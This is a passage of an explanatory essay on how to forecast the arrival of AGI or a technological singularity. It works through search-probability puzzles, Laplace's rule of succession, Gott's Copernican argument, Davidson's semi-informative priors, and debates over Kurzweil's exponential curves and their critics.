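In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), the psychologists Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold studied how these chances change during an unsuccessful search. In their main problem, a person is looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The person opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty.

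The simplest solution came from a pre-college student in Jerusalem, who pictured ten equally likely places for the letter. Eight are the drawers, and the other two stand for the 20% chance that the letter is outside the desk. Each drawer found empty rules out one place, while the two outside the desk remain.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the next drawer | Chance that the letter is in the desk |
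|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 = 10% | 8/10 = 80% |
| 1 | 1/9 = 11% | 7/9 = 78% |
| 4 | 1/6 = 17% | 4/6 = 67% |
| 7 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |

If L is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, and i of the n drawers have turned out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer is L / (n − iL). The chance that it is anywhere in the desk is (n − i) × L / (n − iL).

A forecaster in 2026 might give each of the next eight decades a 10% chance of containing the start of the singularity, and "never" a 20% chance. If seven decades pass without it, the chance that it starts in the eighth rises from 10% to 33%, and the chance that it never comes rises from 20% to 67%. Both rise because fewer possibilities remain, so each has a larger share of the total.

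The event is then more likely than ever to happen within the next decade, but less likely than before to happen at all. An enthusiast could quote the 33% and a skeptic the 67% from the same forecast.

Searchers can become certain that the next drawer holds the object only if they were certain at the start that one of the drawers did. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As he smashes them one by one without finding it, the chance that the next bust contains it rises from one in six to 100%. If he had started with any doubt, he would still have some before smashing the last bust. People who argue that the singularity must be near because they have waited so long are in Holmes's position only if they know that it will come and by what date at the latest.

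The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises because the searcher can rule out the empty drawers. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who immediately forgets which drawers she has searched and may open the same one again. After seven failures, her chance of finding the letter on the next try has fallen from 10% to just under 8%, and the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 80% to 61%. Her search is equivalent to a constant hazard rate combined with some chance that the event never happens. Whether a decade without a singularity raises the chance of one in the next decade therefore depends on whether the failures use up a limited stock of possibilities. They do if researchers are working through a short list of approaches, but they may not if the list has no known end.

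Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students two problems each, one about the desk and one about a bus that might have stopped running for the night. Some questions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of the change. No student gave a correct set of numbers. Thirty-five recognized that the overall chance falls, 27 recognized that the chance for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises, and only 12 got both directions right.

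In about two thirds of the answers, the students held one of the chances constant. Some kept the chance of the letter being in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, which gave the eighth drawer an 80% chance after seven failures. Others kept each drawer at 10%. The correct chance for the eighth drawer after seven failures is 33%. Falk and colleagues suspect that elementary statistics courses contribute to the mistake. Students learn that past coin flips don't affect the next one, then wrongly apply the lesson to a search, where past failures do change the chances.

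The problem became easier when the researchers drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. A third of a new group of 54 students then gave correct numbers. In another survey, 109 students each calculated both chances in the locked-desk problem, and 56% of the answers were correct. But no one in either group could solve the bus problem that came next, although it has the same structure.

The participants were students answering puzzles by common sense, so the results don't show how well professional forecasters would do. But they suggest that many people who are still waiting for something will misjudge what they can infer from having waited, even when they know all the numbers.

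### When waiting is not the only news

Real AI forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which makes them sensitive to years that pass without the event. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Toby Ord, gives one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come more than about 25 years later. Ord divided the forecast into American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one (ending in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for anything later.

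If the current term ends without such an AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else, the chance that it arrives in the next term rises from 35% to 49%. The chance that it arrives after the next two terms, or never, rises from 24% to 33%. As in the desk example, ruling out the first possibility makes both the next one and the remote ones more likely.

By 2029, however, Kokotajlo will also have seen what AI systems can do, whereas a search of empty drawers shows only that they are empty. If the systems improve faster than expected, a forecaster has reason to raise the hazard rate for the coming years, which can outweigh the effect of waiting. If progress stalls, the forecaster has reason to move the date even later than waiting alone would.

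Waiting alone cannot make an expected or median date earlier, so it can shorten the wait by at most one year per year. Any larger drop must have another cause. Over five years, the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to Forethought. The passage of time can account for at most 5 of those 45 years. The other 40 or more came from changed opinions, probably largely because of progress in AI, although changes in who was forecasting may also have contributed.

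Forecasts can also shift within months. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. No automated coder had appeared in the three months since the previous forecast, which by itself was a small reason to move the date later.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his assessment just as quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that in October 2025 Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Two months is less than 2% of a decade, so the elapsed time could explain almost none of the change.

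## What the length of the wait alone can tell a forecaster

The four forecasters in the earlier example simply chose their hazard rates. Someone with no opinion about how hard AI is could try to estimate the chance of a singularity from the length of the wait. Most accounts date AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2026, people will have worked on it for 70 years without a singularity, leaving aside the recent announcements that one has begun.

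### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what chance of another sunrise tomorrow someone should give if they know only that the sun has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for an event that has never happened. Applying it to AI research means treating each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance p of success, and assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

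For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). After n failures, the chance of m more is the second number divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within the next m years is the rest:

m / (n + m + 1)

At the end of 2016, after 60 failed years, the chance of a singularity within ten years was 10/71, or about 14%. At the end of 2026 it is 10/81, or about 12%. The chance fell even though a possible singularity came ten years closer, because ten more failures are evidence that p is small. The mean remaining wait is infinite under this rule, but the median after n failed years is n + 1 years, so it has grown from 61 years to 71.

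The rule gives absurd results for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, by this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of an attempt. It is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. This dependence fades with time. By the end of 2026, the chance for the next decade is 12.5% with monthly attempts and 12.3% with yearly ones.

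The first problem is more persistent, because a forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 70 failures. Tom Davidson adds in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that the rule would give the same chance to any other goal that people had pursued for as long, even building a ladder to the moon. The rule gives AGI and the singularity the same 12%, although Kurzweil expects them 16 years apart.

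### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same result by a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). He assumed that an observer who knows nothing special about the present moment should treat it as a random moment in the lifetime of whatever they are observing. The fraction of that lifetime that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

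There is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of the wait has passed. The time left is 39 times the time so far if 2.5% has passed, and one thirty-ninth of it if 97.5% has. After 70 years of AI without a singularity, that gives a range of about 2 to 2,700 more years, which includes both Kurzweil's date of 2045 and Aaronson's 2008 guess that it would take centuries.

The chance that the wait ends within the next y years is y/(70 + y), which is 12.5% for the next ten years. Laplace's rule gives the same answer if each attempt is very short.

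The main objection to Gott's argument is that observers usually know more than how long something has lasted. Davidson raises it against Laplace's rule, using the example of a building that has stood for a month. Gott's formula gives the building an even chance of being gone within another month, but people know that buildings usually stand for many years. The argument is reasonable only if the elapsed time is the main reason to expect the thing to continue. With AI, people know that ambitious research often takes many decades, and they can see how quickly the technology is improving.

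The moment when someone asks may not be random either. More people ask when the singularity will come while AI is advancing quickly than while it is stagnating, so the question probably tends to come up at unusual times.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's way of learning from failure but looked for a more sensible starting point. In the full report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much research and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

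A prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence in question. Davidson calls this one semi-informative because it uses general knowledge about research projects but nothing about how AI works or how good it has become. A forecaster has to choose four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start of the regime and the definition of a trial.

The first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, is 1/2 in Laplace's rule. Davidson estimated it from comparable cases, giving the most weight to ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures he had left out. On a cautious reading, AGI had a one-in-four chance within a century, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year.

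Davidson's other comparisons gave somewhat higher figures or upper limits. He thought only two technological changes, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, had transformed work and society as AGI might, which suggested a chance below 1/130 a year. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year, according to data from AI Impacts. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a yearly chance above 1/100 for each would imply implausibly many breakthroughs. Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

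If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + N − 1). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table gives the chance of success within the next ten years.

| First-trial probability | At the end of 1956 | At the end of 2016 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 14% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
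| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower a forecaster's estimate only if the forecaster expected quick success. Someone who started with a 1/1000 chance per year thought AGI would probably take about a thousand years, so 70 years without it are no surprise. People who cite the long wait as their reason for giving AGI a very low chance in the next decade are therefore mistaken, because that figure depends mostly on their starting estimate. Davidson found that the failures up to 2020 tended to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but could not by themselves justify a chance below about 5%.

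A forecaster's starting belief can be expressed as imaginary past results, called virtual successes and failures. Laplace's rule starts with one of each, while one virtual success and 299 virtual failures give a first-trial probability of 1/300. If the starting probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the probability of success on the next attempt after n real failures is 1/(N + n/v). For a given starting probability, fewer virtual successes make the estimate fall faster. Fifty failures lower a starting probability of 1/100 to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the change too small with ten and too large with a tenth. He mostly used one virtual success, and sometimes a half.

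The start of the regime is the date from which failures count. Davidson mainly used 1956 but also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%, because there are fewer failures.

One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would add almost 7,000 failed years and cut the chance to 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 amounted to only about 140 modern years, and the chance came out at 5%.

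### Effort as a clock

If each year counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule gives 1957 the same weight as 2026, although AI research now involves far more people and computers. If each unit of effort counts as an attempt instead, the share of attempts made in the last decade depends on how fast effort has grown.

| Steady growth in effort since 1956 | Share of all effort in the last ten years |
|---|---|
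| None | 14% |
| 4.3% a year | 36% |
| 11% a year | 65% |
| Doubling every two years | 97% |
| Doubling every year | 99.9% |

The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. For AI, Davidson preferred 11%, based on growth in peer-reviewed papers over the two decades to 2019, though the estimates in his sources ranged from 3% to 21%. At 11%, research effort doubles only every six to seven years.

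Computing power has grown much faster. Davidson counted from the computing that one dollar could buy in 1956 to the computing used for GPT-3, a language model that cost about $4.6 million to train. Over those 64 years, the price of computing fell about a hundred-billionfold. Together, the lower price and higher spending doubled computing power about 59 times, or nearly once a year.

Measured by attempts, most of the "seventy years of failure" happened in the last decade. The first sixty years are weak evidence about what researchers can do with today's resources. If the growth continues, researchers will also make far more attempts in the next decade than in the last.

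The same facts about AI can give very different forecasts, depending on whether the forecaster measures the wait in years or in effort. If the present is a random point in the total time, Gott's 95% range is 2 to 2,700 years. If it is instead a random point in the total effort, and effort keeps doubling every two years, the range is one month to 11 years. If effort grows by 11% a year, the range is three months to 35 years. The upper limits of the effort-based ranges assume that the growth continues, which it cannot do forever.

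If a forecaster counts every unit of effort equally and total effort doubles every two years, the total grows 32-fold in a decade, and Laplace's rule gives a 97% chance of success in the next ten years. If nothing has happened a decade later, the rule gives 97% again. Davidson rejected this way of counting partly because, even after a thousand years of growing effort and failure, a forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the next year.

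He instead counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. This follows from a common economic model in which technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how much existing technology helps or hinders further research. If φ is less than 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total research so far. With φ = 1/2, for example, A grows as the square of R, so 1% more research always raises technology by about 2%. Davidson then assumed that equal percentage improvements in technology are equally likely to produce AGI. That assumption suits someone who does not know even roughly how much effort AGI will take, but it does not follow from the economic model.

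Under this definition, growing from ten researchers to twenty counts as the same number of trials as growing from ten thousand to twenty thousand. Steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year, so most of them no longer fall in the last decade. But AI still accumulates trials faster than most fields. Davidson treated 4.3% growth as one ordinary year of research, so AI's 11% growth equals about two and a half such years per calendar year.

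To count trials in computing power, Davidson had to estimate how much computing a given amount of research was worth. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, while total AI research roughly doubled. He inferred that 1% more research was worth about 5% more computing. He also tried estimates based on the computation in a human brain over 30 years and in the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems. The table gives his results for the chance of AGI by 2036.

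| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The figures for computing are higher partly because Davidson gave half the weight to methods with a late start, which include few failures. For the combined central estimate, he initially gave the three kinds of trial equal weight and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then reduced the weight of any method that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely.

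The 8% figure dates from 2021. It takes into account only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, and it relies on forecasts of research and computing made at that time. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16. A current figure would also require replacing his growth forecasts with the growth that has happened since, and faster growth than he expected would raise the chance.

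### Whether research is a series of attempts

Davidson's method treats research as the same gamble repeated many times, which is an odd description of how people invent things. Nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1957. An invention usually has almost no chance of being made until the necessary knowledge and materials exist, and may then come fairly quickly. It is hard to say which year of AI research was the first real attempt, or what that attempt's probability of success would mean.

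The attempts are also not independent, because researchers learn from earlier work. A year that ends without AGI can therefore make success in the next year more likely, but in Davidson's basic model a failed trial can only lower the estimated chance of success in the next one.

Davidson accepted that the basic model was unrealistic and tested others. One assumed that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at about 25% and counted in calendar years. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with a single achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements raises this chance because it makes early success less likely, which leaves more of the 25% for later decades. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance was lower for longer, but after about 50 years it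 was within a factor of two of the basic model's.

These results hold only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If each missing achievement has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, as Laplace's rule gave in 2020, and they are independent, the chance of getting all of them by then is 4% for two and 0.8% for three. Aaronson's "million little keys" would justify a late date if many of them were still missing and finding one did not help with the others. A forecaster can't learn this from the length of the wait and has to look at the state of AI.

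Davidson's more general reply is that his results depend on the inputs rather than on the picture of repeated gambles. He expected any other reasonable model with the same inputs to change the chance by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that his argument for this was not conclusive. The reply is a good one for the person in isolation, who has no reason to think any particular decade is special, but it doesn't help a forecaster who can see that the missing pieces have recently been found or that a serious obstacle remains.

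The remaining objection is that the method ignores nearly all the evidence. Davidson agreed, and offered his figures as a starting point for people to adjust. He noted that such a prior doesn't help anyone guess when the next iPhone will go on sale if the company has already announced the date. In 2021 he thought that ignoring the other evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were still far from AGI. But the person in isolation would not know that AI has since solved a Millennium Problem, so by December 2026 ignoring the other evidence may well make those figures too low.

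## Why an exponential curve does not point to a date

Davidson's isolated forecaster never sees how good AI has become. Kurzweil uses evidence that this forecaster lacks, measuring how fast technology improves and extending the curve into the future. But exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles in a fixed time, never becomes infinite. The growth rate is the same at every date, so the curve's shape doesn't mark any date as a singularity. Kurzweil gets 2045 by choosing a level of computing power and assuming that the doublings will speed up.

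### From the law of accelerating returns to 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage supplies the tools for the next, so the pace keeps rising. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the 21st century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Crediting each decade with the pace it reaches at its end gives roughly this figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years.

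There is no agreed unit for progress in general, so these totals are hard to test. Computing is easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He explained this with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power is proportional to W. If computers help people learn how to build better computers, W grows in proportion to itself:

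dW/dt = k × W

This gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate a, then

dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W

and the solution is W = W₀ × exp[(k/a) × (e^(at) − 1)]. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the doubling time itself shrinks. (The general formula in his essay has t² in the exponent, which is slower growth, but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) On the fitted curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over a year in 2000 and about eight months in 2045. W is still finite at every date, and Kurzweil wrote that "from a mathematical perspective, there is no discontinuity".

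The date has to come from somewhere else. AI Impacts reconstructed the steps in Kurzweil's 2005 book:

1. All living human brains together perform the equivalent of about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. People will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times a thousand dollars. They will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, as much as all human brains.
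4. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the amount added each year will be a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at the fourth step, although the curve has the same smooth shape at the third.

The fourth step also requires computing power per dollar to rise a billionfold in about 14 years, or a millionfold if one starts from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which multiplies it by a million in twenty years and a billion in thirty. At that pace, the fourth step would come between the early 2050s and the early 2060s. For it to come by 2045, the doublings have to keep speeding up, but computing power per dollar has already fallen well behind his schedule.

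Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't enough. He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never turned this progress into a timeline, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

### Why the bend is always at the end

Many people see the singularity in the shape of an exponential curve, which is nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. The table shows how a quantity that doubles every five years would look to four people at different dates.

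| Year of the chart | Level that year | Ten years earlier | Twenty years earlier | Level ten years earlier, as a share of the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 2006 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2026 | 256 | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| 2046 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 | 25% |

If each of the four people makes the vertical axis just tall enough for the latest level, they all draw the same picture, with a steep rise in the last decade or so. The bend comes from the choice of axis, because the same curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

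Exponential growth is very common. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. It grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, but nobody expects it to explode. Felten thinks computers are remarkable for how fast their performance doubles, rather than for growing exponentially.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argued that anyone who plots exponential growth up to the present will find the curve turning vertical "just about now", whether they are Benjamin Franklin in 1800 or someone in 3006. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 with a note that the singularity "is always near, and never comes", and that people still believed in the illusion.

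Kelly later added a drawing by Philip Winston. In its first panel, a curve of progress becomes almost vertical 30 years ahead, at the supposed singularity. Winston then extends the curve by ten years and redraws it to fit. The part that was almost vertical now looks nearly flat, and the curve is almost vertical at its new end. The same thing happens with each further extension. If the quantity doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, so the old peak sits at about 3% of the new graph's height.

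In the essay, Kelly also raises three objections that don't depend on charts. Superhuman AI might not make anyone immortal, as Kurzweil hopes it will. Humans might not be intelligent enough to start the process by building a mind more intelligent than their own. Chimpanzees can't, even though they are far more intelligent than ants. Finally, Kelly thought people inside a great transition cannot notice it. He retold a friend's story in which a caveman tells the others around a fire that they are all talking, and they have no idea what he means.

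If Kelly's last point is right, nobody will be able to recognize the onset of a singularity when it comes, which makes it hard to date. This is less of a problem for narrow milestones such as the automated coder.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a single point of infinite growth, but he argued that the level reached still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. The curve had the same shape a decade later, when the network grew from 10 million computers to 80 million, but that growth changed the world.

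Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* argues that observers whose standards stay roughly constant will see a "knee" in the consequences of exponential growth, even though the curve has none. For example, a pond half covered in lilies is one doubling from full, wherever the bend appears on a chart. Kelly called the singularity "meaningless" because every point on an exponential is alike, but that is true only of the curve's shape. A forecaster who names a level can get a date from an exponential, provided the growth continues and the level is the right one. Nobody has shown that a billion times the power of all human brains is the right level.

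### The countdown chart

The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book seems to point to a date without specifying a level that the curve must reach, because its line runs straight toward the present. Each dot is a major event in the history of life or technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed between it and the next event. Both axes are logarithmic. The early events are billions of years old and very far apart, the recent ones are decades apart, and the dots fall close to a straight line.

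The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's book but noticed that this line stopped about thirty years before the book was published. In *The Singularity* (2005), a post for the Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart. He asked why, then, the singularity was still 40 years away.

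A straight line on this chart means that the gap between events is a fixed fraction of their age. That pattern can appear even if history never sped up. Suppose one important event has happened every year since the beginning of time, but people keep fewer records of older events, so that once an event is more than four years old, its chance of making the list is 4 divided by its age.

| Age of the events | Chance of being on the list | Average gap between listed events |
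|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 100 years | 4% | 25 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.4% | 250 years |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.0004% | 250,000 years |

The average gap is always a quarter of the age, so the dots form a straight line toward the present. Someone who made a list in 1800 with the same habits would get the same line, ending in 1800. Extending the line to events a month old gives a gap of about a week, as Drum found. But the events in this example are a year apart.

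Few people doubt that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the chart is poor evidence for this, because older events are less well recorded and that alone could produce the line. And it is no evidence that events converge on the present. If they were converging on 2045, with each gap a quarter of the time left, major events in 2005 would have been ten years apart. The dots would have leveled off near ten years at the recent end instead of continuing down to gaps of a week.

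Kurzweil told Drum by email that extending such a chart "isn't valid", and he repeated this to Kelly. The horizontal axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so it cannot include future dates. Kurzweil said he meant the chart to show only that change had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He is right, so the chart cannot be used to predict a date, even though it is called a countdown.

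Kelly wrote that exponential growth is a straight line on a "log-log" graph, but it is straight only when the quantity has a logarithmic axis and time has an ordinary one. When both axes are logarithmic, as on the milestone chart, a straight line is a power law, in which doubling the age always multiplies the gap by the same factor. Kelly also claimed, incorrectly, that every log-log graph shows a singularity at time zero. His essay therefore treats two illusions with different causes as one. The height of the vertical axis produces the bend in an exponential, while counting years back from today produces the convergence on the milestone chart. His main conclusion still holds, because both illusions move forward in time with the observer.

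### When growth levels off

Exponential growth in the real world eventually runs out of something. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food or space gets short, and their numbers then level off. The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic curve, a kind of S-curve:

y = K / (1 + 2^(t₀ − t))

Here K is the ceiling, t is time in years and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. Early on, y doubles almost exactly once a year. The table compares this curve with a pure exponential that starts out the same.

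| Years from the midpoint | Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic curve, as a share of the ceiling | How far the logistic curve is below the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| −7 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| −5 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3% |
| −3 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 11% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | 800% | 89% | 89% |

If measurements can be wrong by 10%, nobody can tell the two curves apart until about three years before the midpoint, even after decades of data. Kevin Kenny, a commenter on Felten's post at CITP, wrote that predicting the turning point from the curve is "well-nigh impossible" until you have nearly reached it.

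Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses logistic curves to forecast product sales and the spread of technologies, has made this objection for more than two decades. His chapter "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He has argued that society's complexity may be at or near its peak.

The objection shows that an exponential trend won't necessarily continue, but not when it will end, because early data fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. In the example, a ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the midpoint by only ten years, but the quantity would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A ceiling matters to a forecast of the singularity only if it is below the level a singularity requires, and critics need separate evidence that it is.

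Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that overall growth continues because a new technology takes over when an old one is exhausted. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to the last. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil said that adding more machines to his graphs only made this "cascade of 'S-curves'" clearer.

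Felten put Moore's law at about 33 doublings in fifty years, or a ten-billion-fold increase, and anyone who had predicted an early end to it would have been badly wrong. But four changes of technology in the computing industry are not enough to establish a law. Steven Novella points out in The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) that airliners have become no faster in fifty years and that the hydrogen economy people once expected never came. He advises studying each technology separately, and even then trusting the result only for a limited time.

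### Problems that get harder

Even if computing power keeps growing, the problems may get harder as fast as the tools get better. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They thought it would be "a very long time" before a singularity came. Kurzweil's timetable, they wrote, would "absolutely require" a massive acceleration in our understanding of the brain. They expected progress to slow instead because of what they called the complexity brake, since understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

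AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides Allen and Greaves's case into three routes to human-level software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045. Copying a brain would require both a good scan and knowledge of how the parts behave. Research on building AI from scratch was far from the goal and, in their view, was not improving exponentially.

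AI Impacts found too little evidence in Allen and Greaves's article to judge its claims that brain science and AI were moving slowly and had far to go. The article gave no measure of either the speed or the remaining distance, so its claims could not rule out a particular year. Kurzweil's argument about software has the same weakness.

Kurzweil had already given one answer to the complexity brake in his reply to Kelly. He argued that the brain grows from instructions in the genome, which he estimated at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, so its design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished organ. This limits how much there is to discover, but discovering it could still take a long time, just as a short proof can take centuries to find. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can simulate a system from scans without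 understanding it, which is the second of the three routes.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam applies the idea of increasing difficulty to AI that designs better AI. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. If a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, the AI can do twice as much work, but that is enough only to design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next two gains are 19% and 9%, and no successor ever exceeds twice the first AI's intelligence. In an earlier version, which Gwern quotes, the first AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself.

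The ceiling depends on two unstated assumptions, that each AI has the same amount of time as the original team and that each starts from nothing. If every later AI takes twice as long, the ceiling is twice as high. If each one builds on its predecessor's work, as researchers normally do, there is no ceiling, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. That steady growth is still not a runaway, so Naam's main conclusion holds for problems this hard. People have to measure whether AI design is one of them.

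Naam's example is the chipmaker Intel, where tens of thousands of people use computers to design better chips, which go into the computers that design the next ones. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant, so a feedback loop does not necessarily make growth faster than exponential. But Intel's staff did not become more numerous or more intelligent with each new chip, whereas AI systems that do research might become both.

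Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Exponential growth in computing power does not imply exponential growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In problems such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware has brought only steady gains in performance.

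The computer scientist Toby Walsh collected several such arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). One is that if each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, an endless series of improvements can still have a finite total. He also doubted that speed alone makes a mind more intelligent, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Walsh was arguing against runaway improvement, and accepted that AI might reach human level without it.

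### Where AI progress has overtaken the critics

These mathematical objections are as good in December 2026 as when they were first made, but several of the critics' claims about AI itself are now weaker.

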